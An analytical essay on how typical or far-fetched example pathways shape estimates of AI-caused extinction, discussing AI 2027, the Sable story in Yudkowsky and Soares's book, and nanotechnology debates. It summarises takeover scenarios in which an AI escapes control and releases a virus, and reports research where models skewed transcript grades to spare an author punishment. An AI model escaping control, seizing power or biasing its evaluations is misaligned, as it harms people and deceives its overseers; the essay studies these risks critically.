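A direct test would ask three groups how likely AI is to cause human extinction, giving one group typical pathways, another far-fetched pathways and the third no examples. The typical list might read "by helping someone make a lethal virus, by escaping human control, or in any other way", and the far-fetched list "by releasing machines the size of bacteria, by boiling the oceans to cool its computers, or in any other way".

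The table shows what each explanation of the earlier experiments predicts, compared with the answers of the group that reads no examples.

| Explanation | Prediction for typical pathways | Prediction for far-fetched pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Support theory | Same or higher | Same or higher |
| Replacement | Same | Lower |
| Averaging | Same | Lower |
| Changed meaning | Same | Lower, if readers think only exotic technologies count |
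| Sampling | Same or higher | Lower |
| Difficulty | Lower, if the list is long and tells readers nothing new | Lower, if the pathways are hard to take in |
| Faint praise | Same | Lower, if readers think the author knows of nothing better |

Suppose someone given no list thinks of two pathways to extinction, each with support of 0.5, and two reasons why AI will not cause extinction, each with support of 9.5. Their estimate of the probability of extinction is 1/20, or 5%. Two far-fetched pathways with support of 0.05 each would raise the estimate to 5.5% if the person added them to the original two. The estimate would fall to 3.1% if the far-fetched pathways together replaced one of the originals, and to 2.8% if the person kept all four pathways but averaged the support on each side.

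The sampling model also predicts that the choice of list will have less effect on people who consider every pathway very unlikely. In that model, people always move to a more probable possibility when they think of one. Someone who finds ordinary futures much more probable than any catastrophe would quickly leave both typical and far-fetched pathways.

Published accounts of AI catastrophe differ from these questions because they usually tell one story at length, and each added step makes that story less probable. But their writers also have to choose an example, and some have explained how they chose.

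### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes a fictional US company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026, these systems make the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. During 2027, they improve from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task. The scenario has two endings, a "race" that leads to human extinction and a more hopeful "slowdown".

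The five authors, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted to be concrete because claims about the future are often vague. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They call the scenario one of many possible futures and compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. They also think working through the details can make a possibility seem either more or less likely.

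AI 2027 has carried a note since November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings" about the date. Its writers had considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people's general abilities, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The two can easily differ. If someone gives 2027 a probability of 20%, 2028 a probability of 15%, and every later year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that AI won't reach that level in 2027. The note suggests that the writers expected some readers to mistake one detailed example for the whole forecast.

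In *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, one reader listed details they doubted, including the 50% speed-up, which seemed plausible but too fast. They still called AI 2027 one of the most realistic scenarios they had read and remarked that all detailed predictions contain errors, so they could evidently reject a step without rejecting the whole account. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction.

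### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In the first part, they argue that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone, and in the second they tell a story about how that might happen. In the story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which escapes and looks for ways to gain power. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to AI for cures.

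Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction". Each of its turns may seem plausible, but the whole path becomes very unlikely after a few of them. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it.

*Why did you pick this setup?* says that ten stories, or a hundred, might have been more convincing, but that there wasn't enough time or space for them. Support theory would also predict that more stories are more convincing, as long as they add new possibilities. However, when consumers imagined reasons why a product might fail, their estimates of the chance of failure rose with the first few reasons and then fell as they imagined more, so a hundred stories might persuade people less than ten.

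The book shows Sable choosing among several options, and the website describes three other ways the story could begin. AI could improve suddenly after a breakthrough in how it learns, progress could stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm, or AI could spread gradually through the economy until, one ordinary day, it is capable of taking over. These alternatives partly serve as a catch-all, but only for people who notice them.

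Yudkowsky and Soares also chose events partly because they would seem believable. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent much faster, but this would have felt less plausible to readers. They expect the real future to contain many strange details, and call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". In effect, they chose a typical example over an atypical one they considered entirely possible.

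AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that most of the changes made for a 40-minute video version simplified the story or made Sable more like current AI. In the book, for instance, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of ordinary language. A simpler story should be easier to take in, and a more familiar kind of AI should make it seem more typical. If the experiments with short lists are a guide to longer stories, both changes should help to avoid a lower probability estimate.

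### What reviewers thought of the story

The Argument's reviewer recommends the book to people who doubt that a superintelligent AI could find a way to defeat humanity. The reviewer had never found this step implausible, so the story could do little to persuade them further. Similarly, at the Harvard event, the people who knew the subject best changed their estimates least.

Other reviewers wanted a stronger argument rather than a story. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes the middle of the book as a "sci-fi scenario", links its style to Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and calls the argument urgent but "not well developed". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in the question, complains that the book relies on vague theory, parables and the story of Sable where readers would expect evidence.

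Calling a story science fiction does not necessarily mean it weakened the case. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* also uses the term "sci-fi story", but says the story comes with "appropriate caveats". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is probably more comfortable than most reviewers with presenting a risk this way.

Some criticisms have little to do with the story. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat ideas that circulated mostly between 2005 and 2008. Transformer's *Book Review* concludes that this is not the hoped-for book that would jolt everyone into action.

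These reviews show what people liked or disliked, but they are weak evidence about probability judgments. Reviewers choose to write about a book, often have firm views before they open it, and rarely give a probability before and after reading. They also react to the style, the authors' reputations and the rest of the argument. A reviewer who dislikes the story of Sable might have given the same estimate without it.

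### Nanotechnology as an example

Readers have argued longer about another pathway, in which AI invents molecular nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, the engineer who championed the idea, imagined tiny machines that could assemble materials molecule by molecule and build copies of themselves. An AI with such machines could in principle produce weapons very quickly, without human workers or factories.

In *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, a doctoral student in materials science objected to this example. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", or AI that is safe for people.) The student thought superhuman AI was more probable than machines of this kind, and compared building them to assembling Lego by shaking a box while blindfolded. An AI could gain power by more ordinary means, such as manipulating people or rigging elections. The student would have dismissed the movement as "soft science fiction"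 if their introduction to it had included nanotechnology.

This comes close to a report of a reversed unpacking effect, although the student only imagined the reaction. It also suggests a cause that the experiments did not measure. A far-fetched example can reduce trust in the person who offers it, and so weaken everything else that person says. In the hidden-object experiments, the questioner made no argument that participants could distrust.

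Yudkowsky replied that Drexler's book *Nanosystems* had already covered the physics in detail. The student answered in *For FAI* that many readers would not consider the matter settled, and the example might persuade people who already believed in nanotechnology while putting off others. One commenter defended the example as an easy way to answer people who think a computer could do nothing without human help. Another thought the student's own examples were too human. Manipulating people seems easy to us because human minds specialise in it, so the methods readers find most typical may not be the ones an AI would use.

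A decade later, a physicist writing as titotal examined one version of the pathway, in which an AI could use tiny machines that Yudkowsky called "diamondoid bacteria" to kill everyone. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) reviewed research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which aims to build diamond-like structures by pushing molecules into place. In one simulation, attempts to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five with one type of tool and every time with another, although a later simulation was more successful. The project's only experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months, largely because even imaging the surface was so difficult.

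titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. That estimate describes the pace of 2023. When titotal considered how AI might speed up the work, the main analysis covered only about a decade and assumed no sudden explosion in AI's abilities. It is therefore a poor guide to what a much more capable AI could do, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

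Readers drew different conclusions from the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". titotal reports that the writer Émile Torres cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk, calling it "patently ridiculous". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave it as an example of a technology that feels unreal but may still happen. Ten years earlier, the student had warned about reactions like Torres's.

The 2025 book still includes nanotechnology. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list molecular machines and the boiling of oceans used as coolant among the speculative technologies in the story's final chapter. They say that the exact technologies are hard to predict, but that a superintelligence would probably get close to physical limits.

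### What a failed example says about the total

titotal did not claim to have disproved AI risk as a whole, and simple arithmetic supports that caution. Suppose ten separate pathways each have a 1% chance of causing extinction, for a total of 10%. If new evidence rules out one of them and says nothing about anything else, the total falls only to 9/99, or about 9%. It would fall to 2/92, or about 2%, if that one pathway had accounted for 8 of the 10 points. Someone who rejects AI risk because of nanotechnology is treating it as if it were most of the total.

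Some readers of titotal's post replied that the failure of a favourite example should still lower confidence somewhat. One compared the argument to a dispute about a ship, in which Alice repeatedly says the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. She may be right, but her listeners should have a little less confidence in her.

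Another reader thought the comparison was unfair. In this reader's version, Alice expects a skilled saboteur to sink the ship, and she mentions the boilers only because people keep asking how. The first reader answered that if ten methods, chosen as the clearest examples, all turned out to be impossible, people would surely doubt the saboteur's ability, so one failure should count a little too.

Both sides can be right, depending on how good people would be at naming a method if the danger were real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the saboteur can sink the ship. If the saboteur can, half of the methods people suggest will pass an expert's examination. If not, 30% will still pass, because experts make mistakes. One failed method lowers the probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or about 42%. Ten failures, if independent, lower it to about 3%.

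The saboteur's methods might instead be so unusual that people almost never guess them. If 5% of suggestions survive examination when the danger is real and 3% when it is not, ten failed suggestions lower the probability of danger only from 50% to about 45%. Yudkowsky's argument is closer to this case, since he presented nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. One surviving suggestion would raise the probability from 50% to 62.5% in either case, but in the second case few would survive even if the danger were real.

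A forecaster's record is also evidence. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That mistake is a reason to trust his forecasts less, especially about dates. But Shariatmadari adds that someone can be overconfident, repeatedly predict doom, and still be right.

A weak step in a story also matters more if other stories share it. If ten pathways with a total probability of 10% all depend on AI pursuing goals of its own, a reader who halves the probability of that step lowers the total to 5%, whatever technology the pathways involve. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* raises this more serious kind of objection, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things.

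### Yudkowsky's two warnings about detail

Yudkowsky has warned that breaking a pathway into steps can make an outcome seem too unlikely. In June 2013, he suggested in a LessWrong post that slower economic growth might give people more time to make AI safe. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that this depended on five claims. He thought none of them deserved a probability above 50%, and gave all five together less than 1%.

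Yudkowsky (2013), in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, called this kind of argument an "unpacking fallacy". He wrote that anyone could make a moon landing look impossible by listing many steps that seem necessary in advance and leaving out the other ways to get there. He thought people who make such lists often include unnecessary steps, give low probabilities to likely ones, and forget that later steps become more probable once earlier ones have happened.

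An argument's combined probability depends heavily on how it is divided into steps and what probability each step is given. Five steps have a combined probability of 3% if each is given 50%, and 59% if each is given 90%. Yudkowsky dropped one of Christiano's claims as irrelevant, merged two others, and gave odds for the rest. Multiplying his odds gives roughly 51% to 66%, compared with Christiano's figure of less than 1%.

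Christiano denied that he had committed a fallacy. He answered that a specific pathway is unlikely, and that most events that happened were unlikely beforehand, just as any winning lottery number was. His point is sound for a claim that depends on one pathway, but it does not show that an outcome is improbable when other pathways lead to it.

The "unpacking fallacy" has a similar name to the reversed unpacking effect but concerns a chain of steps instead of a list of alternatives. Chris Hallquist, who spent a few hours looking through the research on support theory, told the other commenters that the experiments he found were about something different. Nick Beckstead added that the experiments show people are inconsistent without showing which wording gives the better answer. Similarly, a lower answer to one of the three versions of the AI question would show that the wording had an effect,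 but not whether 5% or 3% was closer to the truth.

In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the opposite warning, that adding detail can make a story sound more plausible while making it less probable. In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, the same error as in the Linda problem. Yudkowsky advises readers to question every detail separately. If China breaks an agreement in a story about a future war, they should ask how the author knows it will be China.

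The two warnings are compatible. A detailed story can make one pathway seem too probable, while a critic who treats that pathway as the only one can make the outcome seem too improbable. Yudkowsky argued in the 2013 discussion that concrete scenarios are still useful because they expose fragile steps, which other scenarios often share. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* similarly recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, because the attempt reveals difficulties in many proposals.

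### How familiar pathways change

How typical a pathway seems depends on who is reading and when. The materials scientist and the commenters who already believed in nanotechnology reacted differently to the same example in the same year. Someone reading a 2023 account today may also find parts of it less strange than its first readers did. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that few readers would have believed a novel in which a company's chatbot called itself Hitler while the company won a defence contract, but this happened with xAI and its chatbot Grok.

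The critic at Changing Lanes later reposted the review with a note about new research from Anthropic, in which AI models graded transcripts after reading that their grades could get the transcripts' author punished. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when a negative grade would bring punishment, and 3% of the time when a positive grade would. The critic took this as a sign that AI might be starting to want things, a premise the book had failed to establish.

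Real incidents could have a similar effect. If an AI agent broke into a government's computer system, for instance, people might see pathways that begin with AI hacking as more typical, especially in that country. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have measured whether people see such pathways as more typical after an incident.

Mentioning a hacking incident might not raise readers' estimates of the probability of extinction. If the damage was minor, some readers might take the incident as proof that AI agents can get out of control, while others might take it as an example of how little harm they do when that happens.
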